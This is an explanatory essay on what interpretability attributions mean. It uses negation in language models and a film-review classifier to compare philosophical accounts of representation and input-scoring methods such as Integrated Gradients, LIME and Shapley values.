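# What feature and concept attributions represent, and how to test them

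## What does an attribution say about a neural network?

An attribution explains the behaviour of an artificial neural network by assigning a role in it to part of the input, a human concept or a component of the network. The part of the input might be, for example, a word in a film review or a column in a loan application. Attributions belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

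A neural network calculates in stages called layers. The input x is a list of numbers. The first layer turns it into another list, a₁ = f₁(x), the next layer turns that list into a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on until the last layer produces the output. Training sets the details of each function f. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. When the input is text, the network splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces one activation per token.

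A direction is a fixed pattern across a layer's numbers. To measure an activation along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, the activation (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) measured along the direction (0, −1, 1) gives 1.5. One can also move the activation along the direction by adding a multiple of the direction to it. For each number in the input or in an activation, a gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation. The experimenter overwrites some numbers, runs the remaining layers and observes the output. This change can be much larger than the slight one a gradient describes.

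### Three explanations of "not good"

Suppose a classifier of film reviews receives the text "not good" and outputs "negative". Somebody might explain that output in any of these ways:

- The word "not" has a score of −0.7.
- A certain direction in an early layer stands for negation, and the activation lies far along it.
- Internal feature 331 detects negation, and it is active on this review.

The score is the easiest to get. Suppose the classifier gives "not good" a 20% chance of being positive and "good" a 90% chance. Deleting "not" then changes the output by 0.7, and that difference can serve as the word's score. Other methods average over many such deletions, as Shapley values do, or use the gradient of the output with respect to the numbers that encode the word instead of deleting it.

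In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built directions for negation in six openly available language models, using translation rather than classification as the task. They wrote 150 pairs of sentences per language that differ only in whether they are negated, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". At a chosen layer and token, they subtracted the activation for the affirmative sentence from the activation for the negated one, then averaged the differences over all the pairs to get the direction. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model translated new sentences.

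With English source sentences, adding the direction negated 87% to 99% of affirmative sentences, depending on the model, and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 95% of negated ones. Nguyen and colleagues counted a change as a success only if the translation otherwise kept its content. Random directions typically had no effect.

The third explanation relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction is called an "SAE feature" and has a number for how active it is on a given token. Nguyen and colleagues looked for single SAE features that could replace the whole averaged direction, and found one in each of the three models they tried. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, shifting activations along feature 331 of the fourth layer flipped the polarity of at least 91% of sentences in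 English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A feature in Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better. The one in Llama-3.1-8B was less reliable, and removed the negation from only 57% of Vietnamese sentences.

All three look like negation features, but they are active at different words. In "He is not happy with the price", the Gemma feature responds strongly at "not", the Llama feature responds at the words inside the negated context, and the Qwen feature responds at both. The label "detects negation" fits each of them loosely, but detecting the word "not" is different from detecting that a word is negated.

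### Mattered, present, used

A listener can infer at least three claims from explanations like these. One is that part of the input mattered, so the output would have been different without "not". Another is that the network's activations contain some information, so an observer could tell from them whether the review contains a negation. A third is that the network uses this information, meaning that its later layers depend on it to arrive at "negative".

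Different methods support different claims about a network. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), input scores show which inputs influence an output, while concept methods and probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations) show what information the network encodes. The survey calls for interventions to support claims about how the network computes its answer.

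Published interpretability claims often seem to go further than their methods support. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or "mediates". It was a pilot study, and a claim that can be read too strongly is not necessarily an error.

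A word like "n't" can affect a classifier's output even if the classifier keeps no record of negation. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) describes a classifier that looks up the words of a review in a list of 8,223 scored terms, adds the scores and compares the total with a threshold. It also discusses a simple improvement, which is to add "n't" to the list as another negative term. Suppose "good" scores 1, "bad" −1 and "n't" −2 (invented figures again). Then "isn't good" totals −1, which is correctly negative. Removing "n't" makes the total positive, so a deletion score correctly shows that "n't" mattered. But "bad" on its own also totals −1, so no step after the addition can distinguish the two reviews. The system also ranks "isn't bad" below "bad", because it totals −3.

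In English, how much a negator changes sentiment depends on the word it modifies. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) gives "good" a sentiment score of 0.556 and "never good" a score of −0.542, a drop of about 1.1. Adding "never" lowers the score of "easy" by only 0.71 and raises the score of "better" by 0.18. A system that handles all three correctly has to combine the negator with the word it applies to, and a high attribution score on "not" is no evidence that a system does this.

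A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose the adding-up classifier had a second number that equaled 1 whenever a review contained "n't" and 0 otherwise, but that number had no connection to the verdict. Anyone inspecting the system could read off the negation perfectly, yet overwriting the number would change no verdict. The same gap exists in trained networks. Joshi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Elazar and others, who found that how easily a probe extracts a property doesn't indicate how much the task depends on it.

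Information in a network can influence the answer without settling it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", each paired with an affirmative version, and checked which of two candidate answers the model rated higher. The models chose correctly on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where they made errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

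The models had detected the "not". By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at the negated phrase whether a "not" preceded it. Inserting the negation also shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases, though often by too little to change which answer scored higher. Zhou and colleagues traced the failures to components in the later layers that promote whichever answer usually goes with the words in the prompt, whether or not they are negated. When they cut those components off from the earlier tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. So the models used the negation, in the sense that their output depended on it, but that output was still often wrong. Similarly, it can be true that the film classifier uses negation even where it labels "not good" positive.

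The polarity flips in the translation experiment are also evidence about use, since they show that later layers respond to the direction when someone intervenes on it. They do not show that this direction carries the negation when nobody intervenes. Joshi and colleagues argue that an intervention supports the claim that editing one part of the network changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not the claim that this part is *the* mechanism. Other parts of the network may play the same role.

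### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Philosophers who study representation distinguish the vehicle, which is the thing inside a system that represents something, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Iwan Williams, 2024) applies this distinction to neural networks, where the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction and the content might be dog heads, curves or having fur.

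Interpretability researchers tend to use "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in the world. Williams quotes a well-known 2020 paper by Olah and others in which "features are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network. The same paper also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the world. In a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, he finds that features are mostly properties of the world, such as the colour red, but are sometimes directions or neurons.

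*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that separating the two senses also separates the question of which contents a network represents from the question of which parts of it carry them. The negation experiments show that answering one question can leave the other open. In the Gemma model, the vehicle's location is known exactly (layer 4, feature 331), but its content is debatable. It could be the word "not", or a reversal of meaning that "not" usually signals. The vehicle can also be in doubt when the content is held fixed. In the same model, both the averaged direction and the single SAE feature flip polarity, so the flips are not enough to determine which of them, if either, carries the negation in an ordinary run.

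The content a network represents may also change from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues found that in the middle layers, processing "not gas" promotes words like "solid". They found this kind of promotion in more than 80% of their examples, and signs that the model was suppressing the negated concept in only a little over 30%. If a film classifier works similarly, "not good" may have become something closer to "bad" by the middle layers, and someone looking for negation there would have the wrong content in mind.

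Even as a name for vehicles, "feature" covers several objects. An appendix by Joshi and colleagues lists four:

- Individual neurons, that is, single numbers in a layer's activation. This was the early usage, and it ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- Directions, along which an activation varies with some property of interest. The averaged negation direction is one.
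- Dictionary elements, the items on a sparse autoencoder's learned list. This is now the commonest meaning, and feature 331 is an example.
- Circuit components, the nodes of a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

An experimenter can intervene on all of them. None has to mean anything to count as a feature, and Joshi and colleagues define a feature geometrically, as a subspace (a set of one or more directions taken together), leaving its meaning as a separate question for experiment. Other usage is looser. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably depending on context, and reserves "interpretable feature" for one whose values match the presence or absence of a single concept. In older machine learning, a feature is a piece of the input, like the word "not" itself. It is safer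 to say "input feature" or "internal feature", and to name the content separately.

A carefully worded attribution may still be false. Take the statement that feature 331 detects negation. The Gemma model did produce the flipped translations, but Nguyen and colleagues found the feature by comparing one kind of sentence, with an explicit marker such as "not" on the verb, and different sentences might have led them to a different feature. The feature came from a list produced by a second network, which other researchers trained for their own purposes. People then chose the word "negation" after looking at where the feature was active. Joshi and colleagues raise the same doubt about a "deception feature", which could be something the model really represents or a useful fiction that helps people predict and steer it. It is therefore unclear whether the claim that part of a network stands for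 negation is about the network, the sentences used to test it, or the person interpreting it.

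## What would make an attribution true?

Someone might say "this internal state represents negation" about a number or direction inside the film-review classifier. On a realist reading, the sentence is true only if the network has a state that carries the content *negation* and uses it as such. A deflationary reader agrees that the state exists and affects the computation, but treats "negation" as a description people have given it. An instrumental reader judges the sentence by what people can do with it, such as predicting or changing the classifier's verdicts.

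These readings can lead to different conclusions from the same experiment. The results for feature 331 of the Gemma model are nearly enough for an instrumentalist who wants to flip translations. A deflationist would still ask what the later layers calculate from the feature, and a realist would also ask why its content is negation rather than, say, the word "not".

### Information, use and error

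A realist needs conditions that an experiment can check. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and turns each into a test. She cuts the network at one layer. The layers before the cut turn an input s into an activation h(s), and the layers after it turn h(s) into an output. The network performs a task, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z of the inputs if:

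- they carry information about Z,
- the network uses this information to perform the task, and
- the activation for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

Information here means mutual information, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h). H(Z) is the average uncertainty about Z before seeing the activation, and H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Suppose Z is whether a review contains a negation, and half of the reviews do. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, and I ranges from 0, if the activation doesn't help predict Z, to 1, if it always reveals Z. The average error of a probe puts an upper limit on H(Z|h), so a probe that predicts Z well on new inputs shows that the activations carry information about Z.

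To test use, the experimenter makes the activation less informative about Z, leaves the rest of it unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives an example from a referee. A model is given "the man with the children" to continue, and assigns "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it relies on a record that the subject is singular, erasing that record should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead moved to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output might be worse, but it would still favor the singular, so the change would not be evidence that it had used the erased information. In the film classifier, erasing negation from the activation for "not good" should raise the probability of "positive" from 20% towards the 90% that "good" gets.

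Leaving the rest of the activation alone is difficult because one activation carries information about many properties. An intervention meant to erase information about singular and plural might also scramble the model's record of the sentence's grammatical structure, and the model would then fail because of that damage. Harding's safeguard is to train probes for other properties too and check that their predictions barely change. Because no one knows how the later layers use the information, Harding also asks the experimenter to reduce the information available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Real experiments can only approximate this, so evidence that the model uses the information is a matter of degree.

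The test for misrepresentation uses inputs that the network gets wrong. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the experimenter shifts the activation towards "noun" and tries to change nothing else. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical, the explanation passes. A network whose activations carried no information about nouns and verbs might make the same mistake, but not because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

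Harding offers these conditions as building blocks rather than a full definition, and she ties every attribution to a task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that tying attributions to tasks makes them too narrow. Someone can use a map of Toronto to get between any two points in the city, and the map should help explain all those trips. Yetman therefore asks whether a state enables robust behaviour related to the feature in general, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. The experiments on feature 331 involved translation, so on Harding's account they can support a claim about translation. On Yetman's account, we would also want to see what the feature does when the model answers questions or judges reviews.

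Yetman adds that the system must be able to exploit the state's information, and that the state must play a causal role in the behaviour. Someone who can use a map only to soak up spilled milk depends on it causally, but not on what it shows about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It doesn't represent the ink to a person who only navigates with it, because none of that person's behaviour has to do with ink. (A belief would have to meet further conditions, such as accuracy and coherence.)

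### Why correlation cannot settle the content

Even when a state does well on these tests, its content could be negation or something close to it. Jerry Fodor raised the general problem in 1987. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when somebody sees a dog. Dogs cause this state, but in poor light a horse may cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and a person who takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". A similar problem arises because the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all come before the brain state in the causal chain, so causation alone doesn't single out the dog as what the state represents.

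Measuring the correlation more carefully doesn't help. Imagine 100 reviews, 50 of them negated, and an internal feature that is active on all 50 and on 10 others that contain "not only good but great", where "not" reverses nothing. The feature's mutual information with negation is about 0.61 bits. Its mutual information with the property "negated, or contains 'not only'" is about 0.97 bits, because the disjunction matches the feature's activity perfectly. Anyone who assigns content by the best correlation will therefore choose the disjunction. This will happen in every such case, because one can always extend the label until it covers the errors. The feature then never misfires, so Harding's third condition fails.

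*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that carrying information is factive for the philosopher Fred Dretske, meaning that a state carries the information that a review contains a negation only if the review does contain one. If every representation had to carry information in this sense, none could be false. Mutual information is a looser notion, but Yetman notes that it is symmetrical, so a negation in a review carries exactly as much information about an activation as the activation carries about the negation. Yet nobody thinks that the word "not" represents the activation.

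Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and others that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows with the size of the model. They criticize the hypothesis that AI models converge on a shared picture of reality as they grow. They argue, for the reason Fodor gave, that similar activations in two models don't settle what either model represents.

### Content from successful use

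Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren trace to Ruth Millikan's work in the 1980s, tie the content of a state to its function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed a version that also covers systems that did not evolve. He summarises representational explanations as appealing to internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to carry out some task. His 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* gives a more detailed account. As Harding explains it, a "task function" is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A state represents a condition when it carries correlational information about the condition and this information helps explain how the system performs its task function.

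Shea's account offers a way to interpret the feature that is active on "not only good". Suppose that whenever the feature is active, the later layers reverse the score of the next sentiment word. Training kept this arrangement because reversal gives the right verdict on negated reviews, although it gives the wrong one on "not only" reviews. The condition "the word is negated" therefore separates the cases where reversal works from those where it doesn't, whereas "negated, or contains 'not only'" covers both. So the feature represents negation, and it misrepresents the review when it is active on "not only good".

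Tying content to history has an odd consequence in Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy's brain states work just as the original's do, but on the older teleosemantic theories they represent nothing, because the copy has no evolutionary history. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Trained networks already have a history of learning from feedback, so the case is less of a threat to claims about what they represent.

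It is less clear which task a language model's history has given it. Harding notes that pre-training and tuning have different objectives, and that people often want to explain a model's performance on tasks it was not explicitly optimised for. The Gemma model may have learned to register negation because this helped it predict the next word, before anyone asked it to translate. Harding avoids the issue by stipulating the task. This makes her tests easier to apply, but it lets the experimenter decide something that, on Shea's theory, depends on the system's history.

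Yetman objects to linking content to success. Someone who lines up a map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and the map helps to explain this just as it would help to explain a successful trip. The objection matters for negation because the models that Zhou and colleagues tested often answered wrongly despite detecting the "not". If the trouble lies in how the later layers use the state, Yetman can say that the models represent negation and fail anyway. A defender of Shea could reply that the state gets its content from the occasions when it did its job, and keeps that content on the others.

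A more serious problem for the realist is that the content may stay indeterminate. Suppose every negation in the training data used the word "not", directly before the word it reversed, and "not" had no other use. "The word 'not' occurs" and "the next word is reversed" would then be true of exactly the same reviews, and either would explain the classifier's successes. A realist can look for cases that separate them. If the feature is active on "never good" and the verdict reverses, for example, "reversed" covers more of the behaviour than "not" does. But if no such case played a part in training, the history that is supposed to fix the content fits both equally well. I think the realist should then accept a vaguer content that covers both.

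### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's deflationary view avoids that problem by taking content out of the scientific theory. She often uses examples in which part of the visual system computes a mathematical function of the light falling on the eye. Both the function and the physical states that help compute it are real. People call those states "edge detectors" because, in ordinary surroundings, sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects. Richmond reports in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that Egan calls such descriptions a "gloss" on the theory proper. The gloss helps scientists communicate and connects the mathematics with the ability they want to explain.

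Suppose that part of the film classifier computes v = s(1 − 2n), where s is the score of a word and n is either 0 or 1. The score stays the same when n is 0 and changes sign when n is 1, so 0.6 would become −0.6. An accounting program could use the same formula to turn payments into refunds, so the arithmetic alone doesn't make n about language. "Negation" is a good label for n here because the classifier receives reviews and n is 1 when a negator applies to the word.

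A deflationist still needs evidence that n plays a causal role. The unconnected number in the adding-up classifier would not qualify, because there is no computation for the gloss to describe. To support the attribution, an experimenter would have to show that changing n flips the sign of v and that the rest of the network responds to v. The experiment might instead show that the component subtracts a fixed amount. The deflationist would then be wrong about the function, even if "negation" were still a useful name for the state.

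Critics reply that a gloss is arbitrary, because if the content comes from the interpreter, it is hard to see why n should stand for negation rather than refunds. The deflationist can answer that the gloss has to fit the ability under study and the system's surroundings, and that some glosses fit better than others. In Richmond's example from neuroscience, activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both the mouse's location and the direction it intends to turn. But the second correlation exists only because mice tend to move to one side when they are about to turn. Ordinary scientific reasoning therefore favours "location" as the gloss, without any theory of what representation is.

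Another objection is that deflationism is unstable. If being a representation is a trivial status, the deflationist seems to agree with those who deny that the brain has representations. If it is a substantial status, a realist can build the deflationist's conditions into a definition. Richmond attributes versions of this dilemma to Karen Neander, William Ramsey, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. For the classifier, the choice makes little difference to the experiments on n, but it affects whether "n represents negation" states a fact beyond their results.

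### Patterns that save effort

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) keeps more of the everyday content than Egan's account does. Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description can have exceptions, as long as it is still shorter than the full list once the exceptions are included. He holds that beliefs are real in this way because attributing them lets people predict behaviour with far less effort than predicting it from physics would take.

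A rough calculation shows when a description of a classifier should mention negation. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 reviews positive or negative, so that listing its labels takes 1,000 bits. A rule that weighs praise against blame but ignores negation predicts 940 of the labels correctly. Identifying one review in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so listing the 60 exceptions takes about 600 bits. Adding a clause about negation reduces the exceptions to 20, which take about 200 bits to list. The clause therefore shortens the total description if it takes fewer than about 400 bits to state.

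So far this supports only a claim about the classifier's behaviour, which could be made without examining its internals. For an internal feature, the data would have to include the feature's activity and the results of intervening on it. The description "active on negation, and reverses the verdict" would have to summarise those data better than a description that doesn't mention negation. More than one description may pass this test. Dennett accepts that two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is correct, though a realist will find this too permissive.

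### Content as a means to an end

An instrumentalist judges the label "negation" by whether it serves a purpose, and doesn't need the content to be real in any of these senses. The claim is testable only if that purpose is stated in advance. For someone who wants to flip translations, feature 331 has to do this reliably on new sentences without spoiling the rest of the translation. It also has to compare well with alternatives, including adding "not" to the source sentence. The same label could be useless to someone who wants to predict a classifier's mistakes.

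The usual objection is that this leaves success unexplained. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Similarly, if feature 331 has nothing to do with negation, it is puzzling that a label chosen by looking at some sentences predicts what happens to others. Bas van Fraassen answered in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that successful theories are the ones left after scientists discard the failures. That explains why researchers who search through thousands of features find one that works on their test sentences, but not why the feature keeps working on sentences that played no part in the search.

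The instrumentalist can concede that something in the network explains this, for instance that the later layers respond to the feature consistently, and still deny that the explanation has to refer to content. But the instrumentalist then accepts the causal claim that a deflationist makes. They still disagree about whether that claim is part of what the attribution means or only a reason to expect the attribution to stay useful.

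### Posits, entities or modelling tools

Some philosophers hope that experiments can directly establish that representations exist. They draw on Ian Hacking, who argued that scientists had good reason to believe in electrons once they could spray them at something else to change its charge. Bence Nanay has made a similar argument about representations in the brain, as have Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini. In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson (2025) replies that manipulating a neural state is not the same as manipulating it *as a representation*. In one experiment she discusses, researchers electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys' eyes moved in that direction more often. Somebody who doesn't believe in neural representations can accept this result. It shows that the neurons affect eye movements,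 but a claim about their content also needs a theory of content.

For Drayson, representations are theoretical posits. She thinks people should believe in them to the extent that well-supported theories need them to explain the evidence. She confines her argument to brains, but it carries over to feature 331. The flipped translations show that the direction has effects, and the effects have a good deal to do with negation. To conclude that the feature represents negation, one still needs something like Shea's account of function, or a decision to treat the content as a gloss. Whether the feature is one of the network's own units is a separate question.

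Richmond asks what the notion of representation does for scientists, rather than what a representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, has a pin-and-slot part that researchers describe in terms of the moon's irregular motion. This description helps them work out what the part does, whether or not the part represents the moon in a philosopher's sense. In the same way, when we call n "negation", we use a piece of grammar as a model of the classifier's arithmetic.

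This makes representation talk a tool, but Richmond is not an instrumentalist. He requires the resulting model to describe the system's causal structure accurately, not just to allow prediction and control. He compares "representation" with "tree" and "fish". An ecologist can truthfully explain a fall in fish numbers by the loss of trees, even though biologists have no good definition of either term.

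The drawback is that Richmond gives Fodor's problem a much smaller role than a realist would. He thinks that when people respond to a fake face as if it were real, whether to call this a misrepresentation depends on which causal processes the scientist wants to model. Treating some cases as aberrations is a form of idealisation. By the same reasoning, a feature that is active on "not only good" is in error if the scientist is modelling how the classifier handles negation, but not necessarily if they are modelling how it handles the word "not". A realist would insist that the classifier's own history and workings determine whether the feature is in error.

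For the sentence "this internal state represents negation", the burden of proof looks like this:

| Reading | What must be shown | What would refute the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | The state carries information about negation, the network uses it for the task, the state can be wrong, and negation explains the successes of that use better than nearby contents such as the word "not" | Erasing the information has no relevant effect, or a different content better explains the successes and failures |
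| Deflationary (gloss) | The state has a causal role in computing a specified function, and "negation" fits that function in the system's actual task and surroundings | The state has no such role, or the function it helps to compute doesn't fit the gloss |
| Deflationary (real pattern) | A description that mentions negation summarises the state's activity and effects more briefly than one that doesn't, counting the exceptions | A description without negation does as well for the same length |
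| Instrumental | The label serves a stated purpose on new cases, and does so better than the available alternatives | The label fails at that purpose, or a simpler method does just as well |

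## What does the score on an input feature mean?

The score of −0.7 on "not" is the difference between the film classifier's outputs for "not good" (20%) and "good" (90%). Calculating it requires no assumption about what any internal state represents, so realists and deflationists can both accept it. But comparing "not good" with an empty text or with "very good" would have been just as valid, and would have given a different number. The meaning of a score depends on this comparison, and the most widely used methods use different ones.

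### Four ways to calculate a score

The gradient score of input feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output f(x) along xᵢ alone, where x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) is the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output by 1. They count this as a defect, but 0 is the right answer if the question is whether a slight change in x would change the output.

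Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares x with a reference input x′, such as a black image. One moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over all the points on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that xᵢ has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. The scores of all the input features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A drawback is that an input feature with the same value in x and x′ gets a score of 0 whatever the network does with it. With a black reference image, for example, every black pixel scores 0.

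LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around x. One makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the network on each, and looks for the linear formula b + w₁z₁ + ... + wₙzₙ that best matches the outputs. In the version used by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, this means choosing b and the weights w to minimise

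E[(f(z) − b − w·z)²] + λ‖w‖²

where E is the average over the copies and the second term keeps the weights small. The weight wᵢ is the score of input feature i. The linear formula is an idealisation, and at best it is roughly right near x. How near depends on the copies. For the function above at x = 2, copies between 1 and 3 give a weight of 0, while copies spread evenly between 0 and 4 give about 0.16 (leaving out the second term).

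Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP method on them, with input features as the players. One first needs a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the input features in the set S are present. The simplest choice gives the absent ones their values from a reference input. One then adds the input features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages these changes over every possible order of arrival:

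φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. With two input features, the score for feature 1 is φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Suppose the film classifier gives an empty text a 50% chance of being positive, and "not" on its own a 40% chance. Then "not" lowers the output by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added after "good", so its Shapley value is the average, −0.4. The word "good" raises the output by 0.4 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is +0.1. Yet deleting "good" from the full review raises the chance of "positive" from 20% to 40%, so its deletion score is −0.2. Both scores for "good" are correct despite their opposite signs, because the deletion score measures the word's effect only in the full review, while the Shapley value averages its effect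 over both orders.

### AND and OR

A simpler case shows what this averaging hides. Two networks each receive two inputs, which can be 0 or 1. One calculates AND, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The other calculates OR, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The input to explain is (1,1), where both networks output 1, and the reference is (0,0), where both output 0.

For AND, adding the first input doesn't change the output, and adding the second raises it by 1. Each input is added second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5. For OR, adding the first input raises the output by 1 and adding the second doesn't change it, so each input again gets 0.5. The two functions give the same scores even though AND needs both inputs to output 1 and OR needs only one.

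Removing one input at a time does distinguish the functions, since it lowers the output by 1 for AND and by 0 for OR. But the scores total 2 for AND and 0 for OR, not the output of 1 that they are supposed to explain. The zeros for OR wrongly suggest that neither input contributed to the output.

To apply the other methods, suppose the networks calculate x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which match AND and OR when each input is 0 or 1 and are also defined for values in between. For LIME, suppose each altered copy keeps each input at 1 with probability p and otherwise sets it to 0. Without the penalty on large weights, each input's weight is then p for AND and 1 − p for OR.

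| Method | Score of each input, AND | Score of each input, OR |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, mostly copies near (1,1) (p = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| LIME, all four corners equally often (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, reference (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must agree here, because both treat interchangeable inputs alike and distribute a total of 1. They can differ when the inputs have different values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1,3) with reference (0,0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight path from the reference. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge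 that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

Axioms alone do not determine which scoring method is right. One can list properties that any fair score should have, such as completeness, and prove that only one method has them all. Lundberg and Lee appeal to a theorem of this kind. But in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function, and that different choices give very different scores. They also prove that Integrated Gradients and the reference-input version of Shapley values are each unique, given slightly different lists of axioms.

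One axiom for Integrated Gradients requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the inputs' sum and the reference is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), Integrated Gradients therefore gives 180 and 36, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms. A user still has to decide which axioms suit the question.

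### An input that is an exact copy of another

Often there is no obvious reference input, and people fill in the absent input features with values from the data. They can do this in two ways:

- Interventional removal draws the absent values without regard to the ones that are present, so v(S) is the average of f(x_S, X_rest).
- Observational removal draws only values that occur together with the ones that are present, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

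These are the same if the input features are independent of each other, and differ most if one feature is a copy of another. For example, suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have a mean of 0. The input is (1, 1).

With interventional removal, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 1. v({2}) is 0 because the method fills in x₁ independently of x₂, and x₁ averages 0. The Shapley values are (1, 0). With observational removal, v({2}) is 1 instead, because x₁ is 1 whenever x₂ is 1. The Shapley values are then (0.5, 0.5), so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

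Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that only interventional removal is right. They see the aim as explaining how an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so how those inputs are related in the outside world doesn't matter. Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in practice, with a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten input features, but observational scores gave credit to the other seven as well. After a tiny amount of noise made every patient's values unique, all ten features got identical scores, because any single value was then enough to identify the patient.

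Interventional removal also has a drawback, because it runs the model on inputs that could never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1 in the example. This is harmless if we know that f = x₁, but nobody trained a real network to give sensible outputs for such inputs, and those outputs can still affect the scores.

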